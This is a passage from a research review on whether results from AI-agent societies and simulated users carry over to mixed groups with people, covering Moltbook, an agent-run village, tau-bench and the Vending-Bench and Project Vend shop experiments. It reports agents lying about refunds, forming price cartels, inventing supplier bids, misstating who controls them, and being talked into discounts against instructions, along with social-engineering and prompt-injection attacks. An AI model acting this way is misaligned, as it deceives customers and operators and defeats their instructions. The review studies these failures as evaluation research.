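Most agents on the site also can't be classified simply as "autonomous" or "human." *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes them as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because their owners' files set their beliefs, style and topics. Some owners' files constrain their agents more than others.

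Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner had built an agent to promote a business project by interesting other agents in the problem the project was meant to solve. The agent chose its own words and decided which threads to join. It said, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." A timing test might well classify such an agent as autonomous, even though its owner had entirely determined its purpose on the forum.

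Agents' descriptions of who controls them are not reliable either. Another owner's agent wrote that it could not post replies without his approval, but he told the researchers that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

The influence of owners on Moltbook's agents matters less for studying agents as participants in mixed networks than for claims about what agents do by themselves. The agents people will meet on real platforms will also have owners, instructions and commercial aims, so data from Moltbook can describe that kind of agent quite well. The data can't show what the same models would do if nobody had given them a purpose, which is what the headlines were about.

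### Little reciprocity, little adaptation

Several teams asked whether the agents formed anything like a society. *Agents in the Wild*, which covers 27,269 agents over nine days, reports that governance, economies and organized religion appeared "spontaneously" within three to five days. It also reports that 88.8% of comments were shallow and that reciprocity, meaning two agents commenting on each other's posts, was only 4.1%. Li found reciprocity of 1.09%, and cites 20% to 30% as typical of human social networks.

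Li's figure for reciprocity on Moltbook is probably too low. The data contained 11.6% of the comments posted in the period, and 39% of those had no author's name, so Li would have missed many return comments. The human range may also come from networks of friends, whereas Moltbook's agents were newcomers reading a feed. Reddit is a fairer comparison, and Lai and colleagues cite research that found weaker reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit. It therefore seems right that reciprocity is weaker on Moltbook, but the 23-fold difference that Li reports seems unreliable. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes some Moltbook replies as substantial.

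The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a study by the University of Maryland and MBZUAI that tested whether agents adapt to one another. The researchers analysed about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from nearly 39,000 authors. An agent's later writing did not become more similar to posts it had commented on. Agents also did not write more of what had earned them upvotes, and the most active ones changed least. The researchers also planted 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts. Only 15 drew any comments, and just five of those mentioned a user or a post, mostly one that was invalid or did not exist.

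Agents in the naming game did converge, but they scored points for matching their partners. On Moltbook, nothing rewards an agent for agreeing with others, and its personality file stays the same unless someone edits it. Convergence in the game therefore did not carry over to the forum, even though nearly all the forum's content was meant to come from agents. A finding can fail to transfer between two agent societies even before people are involved.

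Owners report more influence between agents than the Maryland team measured. In Lai and colleagues' survey, 34 of 50 owners said that other agents' reactions had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, and an owner may mistake a reply that fits the conversation for a lasting change. The influence may also pass through the owner, who reads the forum and then rewrites the agent's instructions.

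### Which findings survive human authorship

If people had written half of Moltbook's posts, the finding of low reciprocity would still describe the site, but it would no longer describe agents, because nobody could tell whether the people or the agents were failing to respond. Li checked one source of distortion and found that removing the four spam accounts barely changed reciprocity.

The finding that agents do not adapt would hold up a little better if people were behind some of the posts. People who post through an agent to advertise something might ignore replies, which would make the agents look more rigid than they are. But these people would have to produce most of the activity to hide a strong tendency among the agents to adapt. The claim that agents spontaneously founded religions and governments would be the least reliable, because a few people could have started each one.

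Among the attacks counted in *Agents in the Wild*, 31.9% used social engineering, which means talking the target into doing something harmful. Only 3.7% used prompt injection, which hides instructions in a text so that the agent reading it treats them as commands. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around the checks meant to admit only agents and ran spam and prompt injection campaigns, so the attacks are poor evidence that agents tend to manipulate each other.

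For a company whose assistant will read such a forum, it matters little who wrote a post, because the assistant reads the same text either way. A defence that only filters hidden commands would miss most of these attacks. The percentages count attempts, so they do not show which method is more dangerous, and a rare method may succeed more often. *Agents in the Wild* also found that hostile posts got six times as much engagement as normal ones, but an agent that replies to a scam has not necessarily fallen for it.

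### Comparisons with people's platforms

Most Moltbook studies have no human data to compare with. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) calls this its most important gap in external validity, since a pattern on Moltbook might be normal for any forum discussing AI news.

Lai and colleagues filled part of that gap with posts and comments from Reddit. They measured how far apart texts were in meaning, using the same kind of numerical comparison as the tangram experiment. Identical texts are 0 apart, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Within a single week, a Reddit user's texts were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.49 for an agent's. Agents' texts were also closer to the most similar texts by other authors, at 0.32 compared with 0.50 for Reddit users.

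The agents' range narrowed further, by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' range did not. The evidence that agents became more like one another is weaker. Among 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% became more repetitive, but only 45% moved closer to other agents. Lai and colleagues did not match the two sites by topic, so part of the gap in variety could come from what people go to Reddit to discuss, though this can't easily explain why the agents' range kept narrowing.

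This resembles the loss of variety in the all-agent story networks, so the direction of that laboratory result seems to hold on a live platform, at least within individual agents. Owners may also play the role that people played in the mixed story networks. Those whose agents stayed varied were more likely than other owners to say they valued originality (69% compared with 39%). Among owners who had changed their agent's set-up, 39% of those with varied agents had most recently changed its model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the others. One owner broadened his agent's subject from food prices to finance when it began to repeat itself. Intervening more often made no clear difference.

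The effect may also spread to other agents. In weeks when a community had a larger share of unusually original agents, the remaining agents wrote more varied posts. The difference was small. Variety rose by about 1.2% when the share of original agents rose from 2.5% to 6%, and an eventful news week could have caused both increases. Nobody assigned owners to agents at random, and owners who care about originality may also choose different models.

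Another natural comparison is between Chirper.ai, an older social network for agents, and Mastodon, where the users are mainly people. Chirper.ai has around 65,000 agents by The Decoder's count, and a sample of more than 117,000 Mastodon users is available for comparing posting habits, abuse and network structure. This comparison can show whether a population of agents would make a believable stand-in for an online community. But it covers only the two extremes of agent share, not the mixed networks in between. If Chirper.ai's agents turned out to be less abusive than Mastodon's users, for example, adding them to Mastodon would not necessarily make its users more polite.

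### A village with 239 agents

In June 2026, agents and people had a chance to affect each other openly at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, where people interested in technology, science and art live and work together. Edge Esmeralda (2026) expected more than 500 people over the month and about 150 at any one time. Anyone staying for several days could claim a personal agent that read the calendar, booked events and talked to other people's agents.

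The organisers' own account is Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. It counts 239 agents, which some later reports turned into 239 residents. A service called Index Network used the agents to arrange introductions:

1. People told their agents what they were looking for, such as a collaborator, a funder or a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. This produced 505 requests.
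2. The software found 9,688 possible matches.
3. Agents negotiated on behalf of their owners. They could ask questions, demand evidence or refuse, and a connection went ahead only if both agents saw a reason for it.
4. People received 572 proposed introductions.
5. In 147 cases, or 26%, the people accepted and began chatting.

A test of this system with agents alone would have stopped at the fourth step and counted 572 successes, but roughly three quarters of those did not lead to a conversation. The agents negotiated accepted matches in a median of 4.9 seconds, while the median time from the discovery of a match until both people accepted was 20 hours. Agreement between agents was thus a poor predictor of agreement between their owners, though some people may have been too busy to answer rather than uninterested.

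Even the 147 figure is hard to interpret, because it counts chats rather than meetings and there was no comparison group. People who eat together for a month get to know each other anyway. Edge Esmeralda had planned to compare people with active agents to people with dormant ones, and had predicted that the first group would make more new acquaintances. Cosmos Institute reports no such comparison, and lists whether the introductions led to useful relationships as a question for next time.

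The agents also represented their owners in spending decisions. Residents created 82 personas called Sims, each with its owner's stated values. The Sims divided a $10,000 community fund among proposals that included 3D-printer filament and a study of trauma imaging. Owners did not confirm the result before it was recorded. One owner said their Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. Asking all the owners to vote separately would have shown how often the Sims represented them correctly.

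Some of the difficulties resembled Moltbook's. One agent gave its owner a personal summary with invented details. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a discussion on the village's agent forum in which two seemingly different agents turned out to be posting from the same account. So even in a small community where people knew their neighbours, the number of names in a conversation did not reliably show how many participants there were.

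Other problems came from agents that did their jobs well. Together they used up the shared computing credits. Residents already had more promising conversations available than they had time for, and after one talk, four or five people messaged the same person to arrange a meeting. Each request was reasonable by itself. Testing one agent with one person would not have revealed the overload, and neither would a society of agents without people, because agents don't run short of free time.

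## Simulated users and real users in tests of AI agents

The most common agent-only society pairs an AI agent under test, such as a customer service assistant, with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. Only the customer is a stand-in, since the agent itself will later serve real customers. If the simulated user behaves differently from real people, the test can misjudge the agent. Researchers call this difference in behavior the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics.

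### How a retail test runs

tau-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The test has four steps:

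1. The software gives these instructions to the simulated user but not to the agent. The agent gets the shop's policies, and tools for reading and changing its database of orders.
2. The two exchange messages. The agent has to find out what the customer wants and make the changes that the policies allow.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state.
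4. The program also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a price. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

### The same agent with different customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. An agent could therefore seem to improve by almost nine points when only the customer model had changed. The exact gap is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs and Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training.

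The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent passed in five runs with a GPT-4o customer, and they took three tasks from each level. The agent's average pass rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%, not far from its 45.2% with US participants. But the gap was much larger at some levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never passed with the simulated customer, but it passed 30.8% of the time with people. On moderate tasks, its pass rate fell from 60% with the simulated customer to 39.0% with people.

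The error on the hardest tasks may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks may have had unlucky runs. Luck is a poor explanation for the error on the moderate tasks, because a rerun should have moved their pass rate towards the benchmark's average of about 68%, not down to 39%. However, each level contains only three tasks.

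| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The last column averages the gap between simulated and human success over the six levels. Speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) got the worst service, and the simulation also predicted their results least accurately. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent passed 33.4% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 52.1% with speakers of Standard American English. The difference between dialects remained after controlling for age, education and experience with AI. But all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so other differences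 between the groups may have contributed. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulated user to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English speakers, and further from those of the other two groups. Giving it an Indian name and home city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home city worsened the match with Kenyans by 8.6 points. Some of these shifts could be due to chance, because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into levels after each change. With five runs per task, a task with a true pass rate of 50% will land on a different level in about three reruns out of four.

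The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with real ones. When a real customer was involved, the customer usually caused the failure, for instance by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. A developer who worked only from the failures with simulated customers would spend too much effort on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

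### How simulated customers behave and how they judge

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the US on all 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a behavioural gap, in what simulated users say and do, from an evaluative gap, in how they and the automatic check judge the agent.

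| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the real user typed a name and postcode and gave further details only when the agent asked. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with real users and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

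To rank the simulators, they compared each behaviour's rate among people, *H*, with its rate in the simulator, *M*:

score = 100 · 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48. An overall index averages four scores for groups of behaviours, one for task outcomes and one for ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

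Simulators matched people much better on task outcomes than on conversation. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with human customers by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels. Two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success rate almost as well as a second group of people, even though it wrote very differently from real customers. A developer who only needs a success rate could reasonably use it for these tasks. The error was 17.2 points with GPT-5.1, a newer model, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator.

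GPT-5.1 rated the experience of using the agent too highly. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

People also disagreed with the automatic check, rating 70.6% of the conversations that failed it as successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what customers care about. But customers can't see the shop's database. Someone who receives a refund that the policy forbids will probably report a success, even though the agent should fail the check. The check can also pass agents that do nothing, because the right outcome is sometimes to change nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which such agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

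The people in this experiment may also have been easier to deal with than real customers, because they were playing a role and had no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out careless conversations, and in a trial it rejected 6 of 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject the most curt participants, those who remained were unusually cooperative.

### Failures that only a difficult customer reveals

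Suppose a shop's policy forbids refunds after 30 days, but its agent grants one anyway one time in five when a customer argues. If simulated customers always accept a refusal, thousands of test conversations will produce no improper refunds. A real customer who argues on ten separate occasions has an 89% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and can then tell others how. Polite simulated users can therefore hide a weakness completely, as well as raise the average score. The same weakness matters for safety when an agent controls money, private data or access to a system.

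Training agents with simulated users may make the problem worse. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators tend to agree with an agent's errors, so the agent can learn to get the simulator's approval without doing the task properly.

Testers can tell a simulated customer to argue or lie. This should reveal weaknesses to the kinds of pressure the testers have thought of, but people keep inventing others.

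### A simulated vending business and a real shop

The company Andon Labs has tested AI agents as shopkeepers both in simulation and among people. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines how much customers buy, starting from a product's normal daily sales and adjusting for the agent's price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. These simulated customers buy less when prices rise, but they can't ask for a discount.

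Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Sonnet treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Staff bought goods from a small fridge with some baskets on top and could message the agent on Slack, where they immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous substances, but they talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. After one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, the agent announced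 that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and others | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff |
| Suppliers | Emails written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, posing as a wholesaler |
| How a customer could get a lower price | No way to ask | Asking, arguing or misleading the agent |
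| Repetition | Five runs per model | One shop |

The simulation and the office shop differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the shop's loss was due to the presence of people. Comparing them is more informative about particular failures. The confusion seen in long Vending-Bench runs also appeared in the office, where the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent employee and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. This kind of failure does not depend on the customers, so a simulation can reveal it. But the simulation could not have shown the problem with discounts, because nobody in it could ask for one.

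Anthropic's staff were not typical customers either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. People at every site tried to fool the agents most days, and the company accepts that this makes the tests less realistic. It calls all its agents "very sycophantic" and says they gave discounts against explicit instructions. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Customers at a public shop would probably be less determined to fool an agent, but they would certainly be more difficult than customers simulated by a formula.

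### Better at business, still easy to mislead

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 for the second phase. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many blind spots. A supervisor running the same model is therefore weak protection against pressure from people.

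Staff then tried other tricks. One persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the agent announced that an employee had won the job. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system. Better tools and models had made the agent much more competent with honest customers but had done less to protect it from dishonest ones.

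In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had done so well that it became "a bit boring", and he doubted that people could do much better. The customers partly explain this, since Anthropic had noticed its staff tiring of the game. The newer simulation is harsher in some ways, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year, far more than the top models.

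Andon Labs has since given agents whole shops and a café in Stockholm to run. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says that Gemini gave a café customer a 99% discount. GPT, which replaced Gemini, was much harder to manipulate, but it also refused to give an influencer a free item in exchange for publicity, a deal that Petersson thought might have been worthwhile. A test that counts only improper discounts would miss cases where an agent refuses a worthwhile deal.

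Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it would be with people. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds in the simulated business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. But Petersson reports that another model, Claude Fable 5, considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not suffer harm. It is hard to know whether an agent that reasons like this would cheat a real customer.

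### What simulated users make possible

The simplest argument for simulated users is that they save human time. Running 31 simulators through 165 tasks once takes 5,115 conversations. People would need about 800 hours to hold that many at the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected of their participants.

Simulation also lets researchers repeat an event that happened only once. Andon Labs had put Gemini in control of a radio station, and it played a song associated with Nazi marches because a listener asked for it. The team copied the station's real history into a simulation and made the request 25 times to each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though zero plays in 25 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Petersson says that agents with a real history seem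 less likely to suspect they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

Tests with simulated users may also rank agents correctly even when they overstate every agent's success, unless some agents handle vague or angry customers much better than others. Neither tau-bench experiment can show whether they do, because each tested only one agent with real users.

Making simulated users more realistic takes more than rewriting their prompts. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans, but uncertainty rose to twice the human rate and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Even after the model was shown real examples, a classifier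 could easily tell its sessions from human ones.

Training simulated users on human conversations, the approach behind behavioural clones, has been more successful, though not always. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models trained this way with which assistants performed substantially worse, revealing weaknesses that had not shown up with cooperative simulators. But a simulated user that is harder to serve is not necessarily more realistic. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to act as a user, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

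*MIMESIS* (2026) reports the most encouraging result so far. It trained a simulator on human conversations, then used reinforcement learning to make it show 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour at suitable moments. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. The advantage clearly extends beyond the training simulator, but all nine test users were also models, so it is still uncertain how much of the advantage would remain with people.

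## What separates the findings that transferred from those that did not

Of the eight results below, the one that carried over most fully came from simulated players trained on records of people.

| Case | Result in the sandbox | Result with people | What transferred | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | A warning lengthened agents' trips by 23 minutes | No change in all-human groups | Nothing, not even direction | They took the road that agents avoided |
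| Shared conventions | Agents in well-mixed groups settled on one name | Human groups did too, but mixed pairs and some mixed groups agreed poorly on descriptions | Direction and rough speed, to all-human groups only | They started from different descriptions |
| Cooperation on a network | The shape of a fixed network made little difference | The same | Direction and approximate level, not mechanism | They varied more and repeated their last choice more often (no mixed groups) |
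| Repeated games with S++ bots | Two bots kept a high target payoff | The target fell much lower | Not size | They cooperated less with partners described as bots |
| Common pool | A trained planner and a simple rule did about equally well, and both beat the proportional rule | The same order, with similar earnings | Ranking and size | Little, though they preferred the simple rule |
| Stories and word search | Agents' stories grew more alike, and their searches stalled | Mixed groups' stories grew more varied, and their guesses scored higher | Not direction (stories) or size (search) | They kept the characters, and tried new areas when a search went badly |
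| Moltbook | Agents rarely replied or adapted to each other | People wrote an unknown share of the posts | Impossible to judge | Unknown |
| Simulated customers | An agent passed 50% of 18 shop tasks | It passed 45% with people in the US | Size on average, not at each level of difficulty | They misunderstood tasks or did only part of them |

### Calibration on human data

The clones in the common pool had learned from people playing the same game. A second planner adds to the evidence that this helps. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed groups of 16 people on a network in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. In each round, a player could pay 0.05 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.10 units. A planner then recommended links to add or cut, and the players could refuse.

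The planner had practised for up to 50 million rounds with bots far simpler than a language model. After the first round, a bot cooperated with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *θ* + *β*₀ + *β*₁ · (neighbours) + *β*₂ · (cooperating neighbours) + *β*₃ · (share of neighbours cooperating)

The value of *θ* differed from bot to bot, so some were more cooperative than others. McKee and colleagues chose the *β* values and the spread of *θ* to match people who had played on fixed networks or under simple rules for changing links. They then tested the trained planner with new groups of people. Cooperation started at about 70% across the experiment, and by the last round it was 77.7% with the planner and 42.8% on fixed networks.

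This short formula includes the differences between people and their response to neighbours, both of which the Llama 4 agents on the lattice got wrong. Other language models had similar trouble in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), where no open model consistently matched both people's level of cooperation and their reaction to changing partners, even when the prompt included the history of play. A few numbers fitted to human choices may therefore be more useful than a language model agent. But McKee and colleagues did not train a planner on unfitted bots, so they can't show how much the fitting contributed.

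The kitchen game fits this explanation worst. Fictitious Co-Play used no human data in training, yet it played better with people than agents trained with a model that imitated human players. Calibration also requires a lot of human data. Koster and colleagues collected data from 4,952 people across their experiments, and no such data exists for situations that people have not yet faced.

### Few possible actions

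People and agents have fewer ways to differ when a game offers only a few choices. The best evidence for this idea comes from research on conventions. All-human and all-agent groups behaved similarly when they chose from ten names, but when players could write whole sentences, people and agents developed different styles, and mixed pairs struggled. None of the naming experiments mixed people with language-model agents, so the short list of names may not be what made the difference.

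The two roads are strong evidence against it, because no choice is narrower than one between two options. The lattice also offered only two actions, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues named after colours to make it harder for the models to recognize the game. The agents still followed different rules from people.

A narrow sandbox can also fail to show what happens when people have more options. Simulated customers in Vending-Bench could only buy more or less, but real customers could argue for a discount. The number of actions therefore seems to matter less than whether people will have the same actions as the simulated players.

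### People who adapt or exploit

In the road experiment, people had 40 rounds to learn that one road was often nearly empty. Only someone who behaved differently from the agents could benefit from this, so an agent-only group could not have shown how people would use it. The agents had less chance to respond because Ezaki and colleagues did not tell them that people were taking part.

McKee and colleagues' planner is the hardest case for this explanation. Cooperation rose even though defectors earned at least as much on average as cooperators, which gave people an incentive to exploit the arrangement. The planner tended to move defectors into small neighbourhoods almost entirely of cooperators, and the researchers suspect that fairness and conformity then led the defectors to cooperate.

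The researchers tested this interpretation with more groups of people. A simple rule that imitated the planner's treatment of defectors worked about as well as the planner. Another rule produced a similar number of links but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell. So people's ability to adapt makes some change likely but doesn't determine its direction.

Agents may also adapt to people. In Hintze and Adami's mathematical model of a public goods game, agents that mimic other players make cooperation easier to establish. Yasseri and colleagues, who describe the model, treat this as a mechanism still to be tested in mixed groups.

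### Agent share and agents that are alike

The road experiment is also the best evidence that the share of agents in a group matters. It had eight groups at each of three shares, whereas the tangram study seems to have had one group per share. Ezaki and colleagues caution that groups needing more people filled up first, so some of the difference between shares could reflect differences between people who arrived early and late.

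In the tangram groups, consensus was much higher with a weaker model at the same share of agents, so share alone is not enough to predict consensus. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* nevertheless recommends a low share of agents for deliberation, and suggests that an intermediate share could keep a brainstorming group from agreeing too soon. A designer who followed that advice with a different model might get the opposite result.

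Similarity between agents explains some of the differences that the agents' share of the network can't. Copies of one model crowded onto the same road, and in the tangram game, the agents' similar descriptions drew players towards them.

But variety between models doesn't always help. It didn't in Maini and colleagues' number game, because some people kept their number unchanged and none of the models did.

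Similarity may also make a simulation look more reliable than it is. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent in all their shop tests. Its pass rate varied least when GPT-4o also played the customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for three other customer models. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

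### Disclosure

Some of the clearest causal evidence is about disclosure, because experimenters can change the partner's label without changing the partner. In the games with S++ bots, labeling the partner as a bot was enough to lower cooperation.

The tangram pairs fit worst, because mixed pairs had trouble understanding each other even though Jones and colleagues used only the word "partner" in their instructions. Labels made no detectable difference in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game. Afterwards, each person made one prisoner's dilemma choice with someone described as a member of the same group, and cooperation again did not differ significantly by label.

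A label can therefore explain lost cooperation when a person can take advantage of a machine, but it does not explain every difference between mixed and unmixed groups.

### Results that come from the task

Some findings may transfer because they depend more on the task than on the players, as with the benefit of random choices in the colouring game.

Comparing several models can help to separate effects of the set-up from effects of a particular model. In Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, changing how often agents were active shifted the strength of the echo chamber by 0.068 to 0.108 in all four models. Rewriting the personas shifted it by 0.194 in GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The activity effect is more likely to come from the set-up because it appeared in four unrelated models, but Ye and colleagues did not check whether it also appears among people.

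The road case is again the exception, because people and agents responded differently to the warning even though the travel-time formula was the same for everyone.

### How much eight cases can establish

The more successful simulations seem to have already included the responses that mattered among people. The pool clones learned these responses from data, and the kitchen agents met a wide range of partners. But the all-agent road groups included hardly any agents that would take the empty road. This interpretation is partly circular, because researchers often discover which responses matter only after people have played.

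Eight cases cannot establish what causes transfer. Six explanations that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. The cases also differ in task, model and measure. They are not a random sample, since researchers are more likely to test a trained planner on people if it already looks promising.

The results of one experiment with people don't always predict the results of another. When Shirado and Christakis used bots to help cooperators cluster together, cooperation rose. When McKee and colleagues gave a planner a rule based on the same idea, cooperation declined to 61.2%. The results may differ because the earlier bots were players who cooperated themselves, while the planner only made recommendations. A fair test of a simulation is whether it predicts human results as well as one of these experiments would have predicted the other.

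### What a wider synthesis expects

Hemmatian and colleagues use research on networks of people and networks of agents to work out which results should hold when the two are mixed. Their summary covers nine features of a group.

| Feature | Expectation for mixed networks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How members learn from each other | Agents give in to the majority too easily, and a built-in dissenter helps | Robust |
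| Shape of the network | An AI at the centre makes the group settle on an answer sooner | Revised |
| Group size | People's capacity to check the work limits the benefit of more agents | Revised |
| Clustering | Clusters of agents cooperate sooner but also lose variety sooner | Revised |
| Change over time | Agents can reach agreement before people have explored the options | Revised |
| Communication | Links between people and agents are slow and error-prone, so repetition is worth its cost | Revised |
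| Beliefs and incentives | Agents bear no cost of failure, and people misjudge what agents understand | Revised |
| Diversity | Mixed groups stay varied longest | Revised |
| Agent share | A few well-placed agents help, but too many do harm | New |

They also think one general trade-off holds in all three kinds of network. In a densely connected group, a good answer spreads quickly, which helps with easy problems. But on a hard problem, everyone may copy the first decent answer and stop looking for a better one. Sparser connections slow the copying, so more ideas stay under consideration.

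It could matter whether a person or an AI occupies the hub, the position with most of the connections. An AI hub can process and pass on messages faster than a person, so the group would behave as if it were more densely connected. Hemmatian and colleagues expect an AI hub to speed up agreement and, on hard problems, to raise the risk of agreeing too early. A human hub would slow the group down but could notice when something was wrong and take responsibility for it.

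They label this prediction a conjecture, and the evidence they cite for it comes from human-only and agent-only groups. Four more of the 11 network structures they list have the same label:

- one person directing many agents
- a person who either controls what passes in and out of a group of agents or checks its output
- an AI that connects separate groups of people
- an AI that handles routine cases and passes the hard ones to people

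An AI that controls who is connected to whom has better support, because McKee and colleagues tested one with people.

The built-in dissenter is the only feature rated robust, but both works cited for it concern groups of language models, so it still needs a test in mixed groups. The expectation about agent share only partly fits the tangram groups, because consensus there recovered at the highest agent share.

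Two of the chapter's summaries also need correcting. The chapter says agents reproduce human conventions and tipping points "almost exactly", but in the experiment it cites, the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention varied greatly. It also says people added novelty to the mixed story network and AI preserved continuity, whereas Shiiku and colleagues proposed the reverse.

In the village at Edge Esmeralda, agents typically negotiated introductions in seconds and people took hours to accept them, which fits the idea that agents and people work at different speeds. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints at a human pace, so that agents don't settle a question before people have considered it. They present such proposals as design hypotheses, because most experiments on mixed groups have been small and short.

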